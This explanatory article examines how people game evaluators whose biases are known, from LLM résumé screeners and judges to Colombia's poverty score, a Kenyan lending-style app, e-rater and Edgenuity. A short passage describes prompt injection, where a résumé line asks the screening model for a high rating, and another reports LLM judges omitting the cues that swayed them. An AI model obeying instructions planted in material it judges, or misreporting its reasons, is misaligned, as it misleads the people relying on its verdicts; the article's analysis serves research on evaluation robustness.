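# How Strategic Users Exploit the Published Biases of AI Models

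## How a known bias becomes something to exploit

Schools, employers and scientific reviewers now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to grade essays, screen résumés and judge papers. Some people also ask them to settle disputes. An evaluator is any model or scoring rule whose output decides or influences what happens to a submission. Evaluators have biases, also called dispositions, which are stable tendencies to favour some inputs for reasons unrelated to the quality they should be judging. Researchers measure and publish these biases, so the people being judged can read about them. A strategic user changes a submission, or the choice of evaluator, to get a better result without improving the quality being judged.

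*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested screening models for self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from people or other models, and found it in most of the large ones. *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, June 2026) put the self-preference rates against human-written résumés at roughly 67% to 82%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's screening model for their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

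A developer can treat this self-preference as a fault to fix. The researchers tried instructing the model to ignore where a résumé came from and letting several models vote, which cut the bias by more than half. An auditor can treat it as something to measure, and the researchers proposed adding self-preference to third-party audits and requiring employers to disclose that AI screens résumés. An applicant can exploit it. The economics blog post *If your writing is being evaluated by generative AI* (2025) openly recommends finding out which model the evaluator uses, or guessing it from the organisation's office software, and having that model do the writing. The post also notes that only the evaluator can apply the fixes. Until that happens, an applicant who writes unaided is at a disadvantage.

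### Why an LLM judge's scores carry biases

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares pieces of text, often the answers of other models. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its input as an instruction, a question and the response to be judged. In single scoring, the judge gives one response a number. In pairwise comparison, it receives two responses and picks the better one. Neither method separates the merits of a response from the rest of the text, so length, tone, citations and the order of the answers can also affect the verdict.

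*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on human ratings inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies. If the raters were impressed by long answers, the judge will probably reward length as well. Self-preference seems to have more to do with style. The Maryland researchers read their results as evidence that each model has its own way of writing and that this affects how it scores a résumé.

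Ye and colleagues measure a bias by having a judge model evaluate a response twice, first as written and then with one alteration that should not affect its correctness, such as extra length or an invented citation. If the two verdicts differ, the alteration changed the verdict. They tested six models for twelve kinds of bias, with 150 to 500 samples for each kind.

Strategic users probe for an evaluator's biases much as researchers do, by submitting variants and watching the scores, but on a smaller scale. A researcher has hundreds of samples, while an applicant has one résumé and perhaps a chatbot subscription. Asking the judge to explain itself is an unreliable way to find its biases. In the experiments of *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), superficial cues swayed judges that often failed to mention those cues in their reasoning. A judge can also be consistent and still biased. *Reliability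 without Validity* (2026) describes judges that gave the same verdict when asked again but had a severe bias towards answers in a particular position. This consistency helps the exploiter, since a bias that comes and goes is hardly worth planning around.

### Four things an evaluator can disclose

Disclosure means making an evaluator's identity, its rule or its measured biases known to the people it judges. It can include at least four separate pieces of information, and users can do very different things with each, though debates about transparency often treat disclosure as all or nothing.

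Knowing which model is the evaluator helps someone who can choose among evaluators, or who can write with the same model and benefit from its self-preference. Otherwise the name is of little use until someone has measured that model's biases. Biases differ from judge to judge, which is why *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) audits eight judges separately for accuracy, position bias and length bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, models moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking of judges when the benchmark changed. An employer who withholds the model's name therefore also makes any published list of biases less useful, because applicants cannot tell which entries apply.

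The scoring rule is the set of features that count and the weight each one carries. Users can game it only if they can change those features. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) gives the example of an employer who prefers tall applicants for a job restocking shelves. An applicant who is 5'1" can't game this preference if she learns of it, but she can contest it by arguing that short people may be better at stocking the lower shelves. The paper adds that users who know the features but not the weights have to guess what to change. An employer who uses an LLM judge may have no such weights to disclose, only a written instruction that the model interprets.

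Measured biases towards features a user can change are the easiest to exploit, and the user doesn't need to understand how the model works. Length is the standard example. Ye and colleagues also list emotional tone and the presence of citations. Their list includes position, but whoever sets up the comparison normally decides the order of the answers, so a writer gains nothing from knowing about that bias.

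Measured biases between groups of people are harder to exploit. Ye and colleagues also tested whether verdicts shift when the judge is told the author's sexuality, race, sex or HIV status. An applicant who learns of such a bias can complain, sue or press for an audit, but cannot switch groups to get a better verdict. Applicants can sometimes conceal their group, for example by altering a name that gives away their ethnicity. Apart from such concealment, the figures that matter most for discrimination are among the safest to publish.

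### Three ways of gaming

Forum shopping means choosing the evaluator expected to give a favourable result. Lawyers use the phrase for litigants who pick a friendly court. Similarly, a landlord and a tenant might agree to let a chatbot decide who pays for a broken boiler. If the landlord has already tried the question on three chatbots, the landlord can suggest the one that sided with landlords.

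Tailoring is rewording or reframing a submission to match what the evaluator favours, without changing its substance. For example, an applicant might describe her last job in the vocabulary of the advertisement. In practice, the substance often changes too. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026), three language models rewrote real résumés to fit real job postings, and the study used the similarity between résumé and posting as a proxy for automated screening. A single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences had no support in the original résumé. Removing the unsupported material eliminated nearly all of the apparent gain in match, but the remaining rewording still displaced more than a third of the original top five.

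Prompt injection is text placed in a submission so that the model acts on it instead of only judging it. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a résumé asking the screening model for a high rating. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material to be judged as one stream of text, and can mistake part of the material for instructions.

Cofone and Strandburg adopt an older list of four gaming strategies from the law professors Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky: avoiding the algorithm, altering one's conduct, flooding the algorithm with false alarms and falsifying the data. Forum shopping resembles avoidance, tailoring is a low-effort form of altered conduct, and the invented sentences in Pappalardo's résumés are falsified data. Prompt injection is new and has no real counterpart on the list, because the algorithms they discuss calculate a score from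 recorded features and do not follow instructions contained in them.

Cofone and Strandburg concluded that there is little room for gaming, because decision makers can check data or collect it from third parties, and a complicated formula is hard to reverse-engineer. They mentioned deep-learning systems that process raw data, but said that decision makers rarely used them on individuals. That was a fair description in 2019, but a model that reads résumés is such a system, and the applicant writes all the text it reads. A user can exploit a published bias without understanding the complex model behind it, for example by writing a longer answer for a model known to favor length.

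### Gaming, improvement and being read correctly

Bambauer and Zarsky use "gaming" only for behaviour that changes an algorithm's estimate without changing the characteristic it is meant to measure, so a strategic motive alone does not make an act gaming. Cofone and Strandburg give the contrasting example of a borrower who learns that lenders look at payment history and starts paying on time. She does it to raise her score, but she also becomes a better credit risk. This kind of improvement is one reason disclosure can benefit even the evaluator, a possibility that *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) explores with a formal model. Such models belong to strategic classification, the mathematical study of decision rules when the people they classify change their features in response.

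The harder case is the person who deserves a good result but will not get it unless she adapts. Cofone and Strandburg call her response strategic error correction: she fools the algorithm, and the outcome is the right one. They admit that this is the more controversial half of their argument. For example, LLM judges mark down expressions of uncertainty and human readers do not, according to research by Lee and colleagues that *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises. A careful writer who puts "probably" where the evidence calls for it therefore loses marks for being accurate. She can delete the word and get the score she deserved, but everyone who reads the text after the judge then gets a less accurate version.

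Tailoring can therefore be gaming or correction, and one cannot tell which from the wording alone. One also has to ask what the result would have been on the merits.

### Two candidates and one point

Suppose a judge scores answers out of ten and adds one point to any long answer. Ana's answer is worth 7.5 and Ben's 7.0. Both normally write briefly, but either can pad an answer without changing its quality.

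| Who knows about the extra point | Ana's score | Ben's score | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.5 | 7.0 | Ana |
| Only Ben | 7.5 | 8.0 | Ben |
| Both | 8.5 | 8.0 | Ana |

Ben's padding works because the extra point is bigger than the half-point gap in quality. If he had been a point and a half behind, padding would not have changed the ranking. Once Ana pads too, the bonuses cancel and the ranking is right again, but both candidates have wasted effort and produced bloated answers. The bonuses cancel only when the judge ranks the answers against each other. If the judge instead passed every answer that scored 8.0 or more, neither candidate would pass without knowing about the bias, and both would pass once they knew, though neither answer is worth an 8.

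Now suppose Ben is naturally long-winded. He scores 8.0 to Ana's 7.5 before anyone has heard of the bias, so the judge ranks them in the wrong order even though neither is gaming it. If Ana then reads about the extra point and pads her answer, as Ben did in the middle row of the table, she scores 8.5 and the ranking becomes correct.

A developer could remove the point instead. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to compare models, did roughly this. *Metric Match* (2026) recounts that AlpacaEval introduced length-controlled scores, which use a statistical regression to remove the effect of length.

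### What publication adds

The damage in the table comes from unequal knowledge. Publication causes the error if nobody knew about the extra point beforehand and only Ben reads research papers. But if Ben had already heard about it from a friend, publication helps Ana catch up. The test for every case is therefore whether publication gave users information they could not have got by probing, rumour or guesswork.

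Publishing a bias often tells people little that they couldn't have guessed. Cofone and Strandburg note that some features are so obviously relevant that people need no disclosure to know that they count, and only details of how they count could add to gaming. Most job applicants, for example, can guess that a résumé should resemble the job advertisement. But other correlations are harder to guess. Hagenbach and Salas (2025), in *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms*, ran an experiment in which people chose what to reveal about themselves to an algorithm, aiming to make it guess some other characteristic wrongly. Those who learned how the algorithm worked spotted correlations that people otherwise missed. Publication may also reveal the size of an effect, which a person who can submit only once can hardly measure.

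Users can also act on a published bias that their evaluator does not have. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested six judges on eleven types of bias and found that the most advanced ones generally gave the biased versions lower scores than the clean originals. Padding an answer for a judge like that could lower its score. Users' beliefs about an evaluator therefore need to be distinguished from its actual biases, and a trick's popularity is not evidence that it worked.

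Researchers who publish a bias have to guess in advance how people might exploit it. *Context Over Content* (2026), which was released with all its code and prompts, found that LLM judges become more lenient when the surrounding text signals that something is at stake. The paper considers silence the greater risk because automated safety evaluators are already in wide use. That reasoning is strongest when outsiders can test the same judges and find the leniency themselves, and weaker when finding it takes hundreds of controlled comparisons and operators are slow to fix it.

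## Two field tests of revealing a scoring rule: Colombia and Kenya

The cleanest way to measure the effect of disclosing a scoring rule is to tell some people the rule, leave others uninformed and compare the results. Three economists ran that experiment in Kenya with a smartphone app. Colombia allows a rougher, before-and-after comparison, because the government gave local officials the formula for its poverty score about three years after it started using the score. Both evaluators were explicit formulas rather than language models, so it is clear exactly what people learned when they saw them.

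### Colombia: officials receive the formula

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households for a survey called the Census of the Poor, or SISBEN. Each answer to about 24 questions was worth a fixed number of points, which added up to a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. For example, a cement floor scored 3.7 points more than a dirt floor, and a main earner with a university degree scored 11.5 more than one with no schooling. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software that calculated the scores, but each municipality chose when to hold its interviews and processed the answers itself.

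Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, traced how the scores changed after the formula was released. Municipal administrators received it sometime after July 1997, in a training presentation that also circulated as a pamphlet. The pamphlet was meant for the people who ran the survey. At the time, many families still believed that an interview was enough to qualify.

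Camacho and Conover's 2010 draft covers about 18 million people in the poorer neighbourhoods of Colombian towns and cities. From 1994 to 1997, the distribution of scores was smooth around the cut-off of 47. In 1998 a sharp drop appeared there, with many people at or just under 47 and far fewer just above it. The estimated drop was below 0.1 percentage points of the distribution in each of the first four years, which is not statistically different from zero. It was 0.87 points in 1998 and reached 1.68 in 2001.

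To find out how the scores had been lowered, Camacho and Conover recalculated them from the recorded answers. The results usually matched the scores on file, so whoever cheated had mostly changed the answers rather than the calculation. Anyone who knew the formula could work out which answers would produce a score below 47. The economists also looked for families whose answers were almost identical to those of another family in the same municipality and month, and flagged about 415,000 people in places where such repeats were common. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with 50% of people in a 1993 national survey. Interviews for 91% of them took place after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews covering about 45,000 people on a single day. These people lived in different neighbourhoods, but they all scored 31, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk had handled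 every case.

The economists made a back-of-the-envelope estimate that about three million people had false scores between 1994 and 2003, in a country of roughly 40 million. That is equal to a third of the number who should have qualified, and the money involved came to about 7% of the health and social security budget. The estimate covers the whole period, so it does not measure the effect of the pamphlet alone.

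Local politicians had a motive to manipulate scores, since a family that gained health insurance might vote for them in return. Before the release, the number of interviews rose around mayoral elections, most clearly in 1997. After the release, the cliff at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral race had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before an election. The strategic user in Colombia was therefore often an official with access to the data, and the family being scored may not have been involved.

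A cliff at a cut-off can have innocent causes, and Camacho and Conover checked several. They counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47 or anywhere else, so the the cliff did not come from the formula having more ways to produce scores just below 47 than just above it. Rising poverty does not explain the cliff either, because it appeared a year before Colombia's 1999 recession. When the economists applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, the scores ran smoothly through the cut-off. They also checked whether municipalities had become better at finding the poor, or whether poorer municipalities had held their interviews later, but neither the poverty of the municipalities holding interviews nor the mix of neighbourhoods within them changed in a way that would explain the pattern. Dishonest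 families and lenient interviewers could have lowered scores in general, but that would not explain why the cliff appeared in 1998 and exactly at 47.

During the same years, families were also learning that they needed a low score and not merely an interview, which would have increased the demand for favours even without the pamphlet. And because the formula went to municipal officials in general, there are no uninformed municipalities to compare them with. But municipal offices had the scoring software from the start. Officials could have probed it by entering different answers and watching the score, yet no cliff appeared until the formula was out. Officials probably learned something from the pamphlet that they had not worked out for themselves, or it at least saved them the trouble.

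The government's second census, which began in 2003, had a new questionnaire and a secret formula, but the manipulation continued. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents cheating by individuals in that census. According to Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights organisation, the planning agency later changed the formula again so that it also predicts a household's capacity to earn income, and the authorities began checking answers against 34 public and private databases.

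### Kenya: cash for looking rich to an app

Unlike the Colombian case, the experiment in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) included a randomly chosen group who did not know the rule. The researchers gave 1,557 adults in Nairobi an app that recorded how they used their phones, including the number of calls and texts but not their content. The app imitated the digital lenders that had become popular in Kenya, which use the same sort of data to decide on loans. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they offered cash to people whom the app classified in a certain way.

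In one week a participant might read that she could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that she was a high earner. In another week the target might be intelligence. The payment rose with the app's estimate, from a minimum of 50 shillings. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only the target and the reward, while others also saw the formula in plain words. The study's online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), gives an example: a base of 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every ten calls made. Participants who saw the formula could also use sliders on a screen to see what any change in their behaviour would earn them.

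The researchers knew each participant's actual characteristics from a survey, so they could compare every payment with the one that the person should have received. Their measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error, a kind of average miss that gives large misses extra weight. They tested a standard rule, fitted to ordinary phone use, and a robust rule, which they had built to anticipate manipulation. A later version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, reports these errors across all targets:

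| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule did only 9.3% worse than the secret standard rule, so switching rules removed 59% of the loss from disclosure. Disclosure made the robust rule about 11% worse than when it was secret. The 23% and 9.3% figures are above zero but fairly imprecise, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The 2020 version reported similar losses of 23% and 8% from about a fifth as many weeks of data, but its margins of error were too wide to rule out zero loss.

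The rules were not very accurate even before they were disclosed. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in participants' incomes, and the typical error was almost as large as the average payment. Disclosure made the rules worse, and the percentage by which it did so could be quite different for an accurate rule.

Participants who knew only the target were bad at guessing which behaviour the rule rewarded. The standard rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. On average, people who had not seen it made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded, while people who had seen it made more calls and sent fewer texts. Each of these averages is too noisy to mean much alone, but across all the rules, behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 75.4% of comparisons when people knew the rule and in only 38.5% when they did not. Without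 the rule, the prospect of money raised the standard rule's error only slightly, from $3.66 in weeks when nobody had a reason to change their behaviour to $3.78 when people were trying to beat a rule they could not see. Most of the added error therefore came from disclosing the rule, which is stronger evidence for an effect of disclosure than anything in the Colombian data.

A determined person with enough time can work out a secret rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. The participants in Nairobi had little chance to probe the rule this way, because their only feedback was one payment a week.

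### How the robust rule limited the damage

To build the robust rule, the researchers first paid people to change one behaviour at a time, for example by offering 3 shillings for each text sent, and measured how much the behaviour changed. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours. They then chose the weights that would predict best after people had adjusted to them.

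In their model, a behaviour shifts by its weight in the formula divided by the cost of manipulating it. The standard rule for income deducted about 0.40 US cents per outgoing text and added 0.63 cents per outgoing call. The estimated cost was 0.035 for texts and 0.48 for calls, so a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only about one extra call. The robust rule therefore cut the penalty on outgoing texts to 0.11 cents and left the reward for calls almost unchanged, at 0.54 cents. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

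In Nairobi, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation about twice as easy as someone at the 10th, so subtracting the same amount from every payment would not fully correct for it. These differences also limit how much it helps for everyone to know the formula. In the example of Ana and Ben, the ranking recovered once both knew about the extra point because both could pad an answer equally easily.

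The model greatly overestimated how much disclosure would reduce the standard rule's accuracy. It predicted an error of $7.78 after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64, so people gamed the rule much less than the estimated costs implied. This was despite the researchers having discussed ways to change each kind of behaviour with them at enrolment. However, participants had only a week to respond to each rule and a few dollars to gain, so a lender or employer that publishes a rule permanently should probably expect more gaming than a week-long test would show.

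### What carries over to language models

The most transferable idea in the Kenyan study is probably that some behaviors are harder to change than others. A person who sends fewer texts gives something up, whereas a chatbot can reword a cover letter in seconds. By the logic of the robust rule, an evaluator of written work should give little weight to wording, because it is so easy to change. The Kenyan researchers could reduce a behavior's weight by editing one number. A language model has no single number for length or tone, so its operator has to retrain it, change its instructions or correct its scores afterwards, as AlpacaEval did for length.

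The wrong guesses in Nairobi suggest that publication matters most when a bias is counterintuitive, like the LLM judges' penalty for expressing uncertainty.

Strategic users also get less precise information from a list of biases than from a formula. A Kenyan participant could calculate what ten more calls were worth, and a Colombian official could see which answers would bring a family under 47. A measured bias is an average over many test answers, and it may depend on the judge's instructions. Gao and colleagues ran their six judges with a detailed rubric and with a much barer prompt, to see whether biases surface more when a judge has no guidance. An applicant who reads that a model favours long answers doesn't know what instructions the employer wrote, how many points another paragraph would add, or whether it would still help after she changed the tone and added citations.

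A list of biases can also go out of date quickly. Colombia's formula stayed in use for about six years after the release, and the cliff was still growing in 2001, so officials who were slow to learn the formula could still benefit from it. Developers replace language models much faster, and a new version may lack an old bias or have a new one. Such changes protect an evaluator only from users who rely on the published list, because someone with access to the current version can test it directly.

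The damage would also be harder to measure. The researchers in Kenya could compare the app's estimates with survey answers. An essay or a scientific paper usually has no independent measure of merit, so people would have to agree on what each submission deserved before they could calculate an equivalent of the 23%.

The obvious next experiment would take people whose work a language model judges, tell a random half of them about its measured biases, and compare what the two halves submit. A limited search found no such study from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The nearest match was *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a randomised experiment at the machine-learning conference ICML between January and April 2026. It assigned 1,008 reviewers to a conservative policy on using language models and 912 to a permissive one, then compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers.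 The experiment can show how the policies affected reviews, but it did not vary what authors knew about the models' biases, so it cannot show whether that knowledge would have changed how they wrote.

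## Automated essay grading, from e-rater to language models

Testing companies have no independent measure of an essay's merit, so they compare the machine's score with the scores of trained human readers. A wide gap suggests that the machine has misjudged the essay.

In 2008 the Educational Testing Service (ETS) began scoring essays on its graduate admissions test, the GRE, with a program called e-rater alongside human readers. According to *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), e-rater measures features of an essay, such as its grammatical errors, organisation and vocabulary complexity, and combines them using weights fitted by statistical regression to match human readers' scores. In the version described there, nine of the eleven features concerned the quality of the writing, and the other two compared the essay's vocabulary with that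 of other essays on the same question.

Each feature is a proxy, something a computer can count that tends to accompany good writing. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, gives the example of vocabulary, which e-rater judged by the length and rarity of the words. He compares such proxies to a room lined with books, whose owner is probably well read but could have bought the books by the foot. A writer who learns the proxies can supply them without the quality they are supposed to indicate.

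### Experts who knew how e-rater worked

Years before ETS used e-rater on the GRE, its researchers invited people to try to fool the program. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) gave writers a description of e-rater's general approach, its techniques and the cue words it looked for. Writers were asked to write two essays on each of two questions, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Twenty-seven people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists, wrote 63 essays in total. Two trained readers who did not know what the writers were attempting graded the essays on the GRE's six-point scale.

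The writers expected e-rater to overrate 30 of the essays, and it overrated 26 of them, eight by at least two points. They had less success getting e-rater to underrate essays. It underrated 10 of the 24 they expected it to, none by more than two points.

The biggest gaps came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times, either exactly or with light rewording. Writers also got away with rambling and faulty logic if they used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. The underrated essays had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions, according to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), a position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English. Someone who writes like that in good faith loses marks for a skill that human readers value.

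Wendler and Bridgeman give the agreement between the scores:

| | Two human readers | E-rater and a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 52% | 34% |
| Within one point | 92% | 65% |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.42 and 0.37 |

E-rater appears to do much better on essays not written to fool it. In a later ETS study of ordinary GRE essays, its scores on one of the two essay types correlated at about 0.79 with a human reader's, compared with 0.74 between two human readers. The program had changed since the earlier study, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, a grader can agree with people on sincere essays and fail badly on strategic ones, because its proxies are no longer reliable signs of good writing when writers produce them just to raise their scores.

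The 2001 study shows what informed experts could do, but not how much the description helped them, because it had no comparison group of writers who tried the same thing without the description. Some of the tricks needed little inside knowledge, since anyone who suspects that a computer rewards length might try pasting a paragraph twice.

ETS used the results to improve the program, and later versions flag essays with that kind of repetition and send them to human readers. ETS also decided against letting e-rater set any part of a GRE essay's score. Under the arrangement that Wendler and Bridgeman describe, one person grades the essay and e-rater serves as a check. If the two scores differ, a second person reads the essay and the result is the average of the human scores, so a writer who fools e-rater gets no extra marks from it.

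### BABEL: nonsense built from published features

In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three undergraduates built BABEL, the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, which turns one to three keywords into an essay. Its sentences are mostly grammatical and full of rare words, but they mean nothing. Perelman says they based the design largely on the proxies described in a paper about e-rater that Yigal Attali and Jill Burstein published in 2006. They built the program in four weeks, meeting once a week.

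Perelman tested the essays on Score It Now, a website where ETS sold practice versions of the GRE writing test. All 38 essays scored at least 4 out of 6. Length mattered a great deal. Of the 16 essays that received a 6, 14 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit of 1,000. BABEL normally wrote about 500 words, so Perelman made the longer submissions by combining two essays generated from the same keywords. The online magazine Motherboard also submitted two BABEL essays to the practice site, and *Smart Students, Dumb Algorithms* reports that both scored 4.

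BABEL's essays also earned high scores from three other scoring engines, although BABEL was designed mainly from the description of e-rater. The engines apparently relied on similar proxies. If so, a company gains little by keeping its features secret once a competitor has published similar ones. Pearson refused to let Perelman test a fifth engine, its Intelligent Essay Assessor, saying that he wanted to show why it didn't work.

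ETS responded four years later with a detector, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). The paper first confirmed the problem on a larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 real exam questions, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version was stricter on three of the five writing tasks and gave many more 3s, but scores barely changed on the fourth task and did not change on the fifth, which asks people to compare two sources in a test of English as a foreign language.

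The researchers then trained a classifier, using features e-rater already measured, to distinguish BABEL essays from sincere essays with similar e-rater scores. The classifier made no errors on 41,260 essays it had not seen. This was possible because BABEL uses its tricks so heavily that its essays did not overlap with the sincere ones on e-rater's measure of vocabulary sophistication.

To check whether their detector would wrongly flag honest candidates, Cahill and colleagues ran it on 434,656 real exam essays. It flagged 90, and human readers had given all but one of these the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score. In a real exam, a flagged essay would go to another human reader. ETS later obtained a patent on the method, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2023) describe in *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*.

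Perelman objected that the detector solved a problem that did not exist, because nobody can run BABEL in an exam hall. He had built the program to show that e-rater's scores did not depend on meaning, and e-rater still gave gibberish high marks on several tasks. He expected that a student who memorised rare words and padded her paragraphs would get past the detector. Cahill and colleagues concede much of this, calling BABEL an extreme case and saying that an essay mixing some nonsense with reasonable text may be harder to identify.

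A more general measure calculates how closely the words of an essay are related in meaning. BABEL essays scored lower on it than sincere ones on all five tasks. The two groups' scores barely overlapped on four of the tasks, but they overlapped considerably on the comparison of two sources, where a cut-off strict enough to flag the nonsense essays would also have flagged honest candidates.

### How much could a real candidate gain?

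BABEL shows that e-rater could be badly wrong, but not that candidates benefit from its errors. A 2014 ETS experiment, which both sides cite, came closer to what a candidate might do. The researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman objects that this is only ten words in a 200-word essay. A coached candidate could change more than that, though far less than BABEL does, and neither experiment tests that range.

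Some evidence comes from the GRE, where e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools there might have students memorise long passages that are grammatical and well organised but only loosely related to the question. A human reader notices this and marks the essay down. But later ETS research found that e-rater penalised grammatical errors too little and gave too much credit for length, which could produce such a gap without any gaming. The discrepancy was one reason ETS chose to use e-rater only as a check.

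This arrangement may not have lasted. According to an ETS web page from March 2020, quoted by Perelman, the final score is the average of the two when e-rater and the human reader closely agree. Suppose that a reader gives an essay a 4, e-rater gives it a 5, and ETS counts this as close agreement. The candidate then gets 4.5, half a point more than the reader gave. Averaging therefore rewards modest padding. Pure nonsense, the kind of cheating that attracts publicity, would still gain nothing, because a reader would give it the lowest mark and the disagreement would bring in a second person.

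As part of his remedy, Perelman wants ETS to tell every applicant what e-rater's criteria are. The same ETS page told candidates that the scoring emphasised critical thinking over grammar and mechanics. He argues that candidates who couldn't afford a preparation course might believe this, while coached candidates learned which features the machine rewarded. Uncoached candidates are in the same position as Ana when only Ben has heard about the extra point. Attali and Burstein's paper had been public since 2006, but a paper in a technical journal mainly informs people who read such journals or pay someone else to read them.

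ETS also benefited from the publication of e-rater's features. It allowed Perelman's team to attack e-rater, and ETS then fixed some of the weaknesses the team found. Cahill and colleagues write that developers will not think of everything and rely to some extent on the writing community to find weaknesses.

### Edgenuity: pupils work out the rule

During the pandemic, many American schools taught through Edgenuity, an online learning platform. In September 2020, 12-year-old Lazare Simmons got 50 out of 100 for his first short answer in history class. The mark came back within seconds, so his mother Dana, a historian at the University of California, guessed that software was grading him and set out to learn how it worked.

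Edgenuity's grading was easy to probe. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020), drawing on a report in The Verge, explains that the platform revealed the correct answers at the end of an assignment. Simmons inferred that it was searching pupils' answers for certain keywords. Her son began writing two proper sentences followed by a string of loosely related words, and got full marks from then on. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes her remark that he had gone from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing", and the advice she posted on Twitter for other pupils on the platform.

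Pupils elsewhere had already found similar shortcuts. Two pupils at other high schools told The Verge that they often pasted the question into the answer box, since the question was likely to contain the keywords. One of them said this had earned full credit "pretty much every time" for a whole semester. A few years earlier, another pupil had submitted batches of related words when he had no idea of the answer, and this had usually worked.

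The Simmons family worked out the rule themselves, but Edgenuity also published it on its website. Both articles quote the site, which stated that on some questions an answer with none of the keywords would get 0% and an answer with at least one would get 100%. On others, the mark depended on how many keywords the answer included. The website did not list the keywords for each question, but a pupil could usually guess them from the lesson. Publication seems to have contributed little, because pupils discovered the trick by trial and error, and a tweet and a few news stories spread it much further than the company's help page had.

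An Edgenuity pupil had far more chances to learn than the participants in Nairobi, because she got a mark for each assignment almost at once and could then see the right answer. With that feedback, hiding the rule would probably have delayed its discovery by only a few days.

These accounts come from a handful of pupils on a platform used by more than 20,000 schools, so they can't show how common the practice was or how much it raised final grades. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* points out that short-answer questions were only a small part of the work. Teachers could also review and change the software's marks, a human check much like the GRE's, but pupils complained that teachers did not seem to do so.

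Other software for grading short answers has had the same weakness to varying degrees. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Derrick Higgins and Michael Heilman lengthened pupils' answers, reused words from the question or added general academic vocabulary, then ran the altered answers through three open-source graders. Some of these simple changes had large effects, but the effects differed greatly between graders, and one could not predict them from a grader's design. A pupil with a full technical description of a grader may therefore still not know which trick will work.

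### What changes when a language model does the grading

A language model represents the meaning of a text well enough that a list of keywords or a page of BABEL output should no longer pass for a good answer. But a grader that responds to content can still be biased towards form.

E-rater rewarded long essays partly because human readers tend to give them higher marks, and a language model may do so for the same reason. LLM judges also penalize expressions of uncertainty, which could do more harm in schools than elsewhere because pupils are supposed to be learning when to qualify a claim. An LLM might give a higher mark to a history essay that treats a disputed cause as settled than to one that acknowledges the dispute.

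Language models have also changed what pupils hand in. *AI-generated Essays* (Wang, 2024) examined essays by popular language models and found limitations in the way e-rater scores them. It recommends adding features that capture deeper thinking and changing the weights of the existing ones. A chatbot writes long, error-free, well-organised paragraphs in seconds, so those qualities no longer indicate much about the pupil. ETS's BABEL detector would probably not help, because it depends on odd vocabulary, and chatbot prose reads like competent human writing.

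If the grader is a language model, its preference for its own writing could add to the advantage, as it did for résumés. Pupils who write their own essays would then be at a disadvantage to classmates who submit text generated by the same model. The size of the effect on essays can't be inferred from résumés, because essays are longer and answer a set question.

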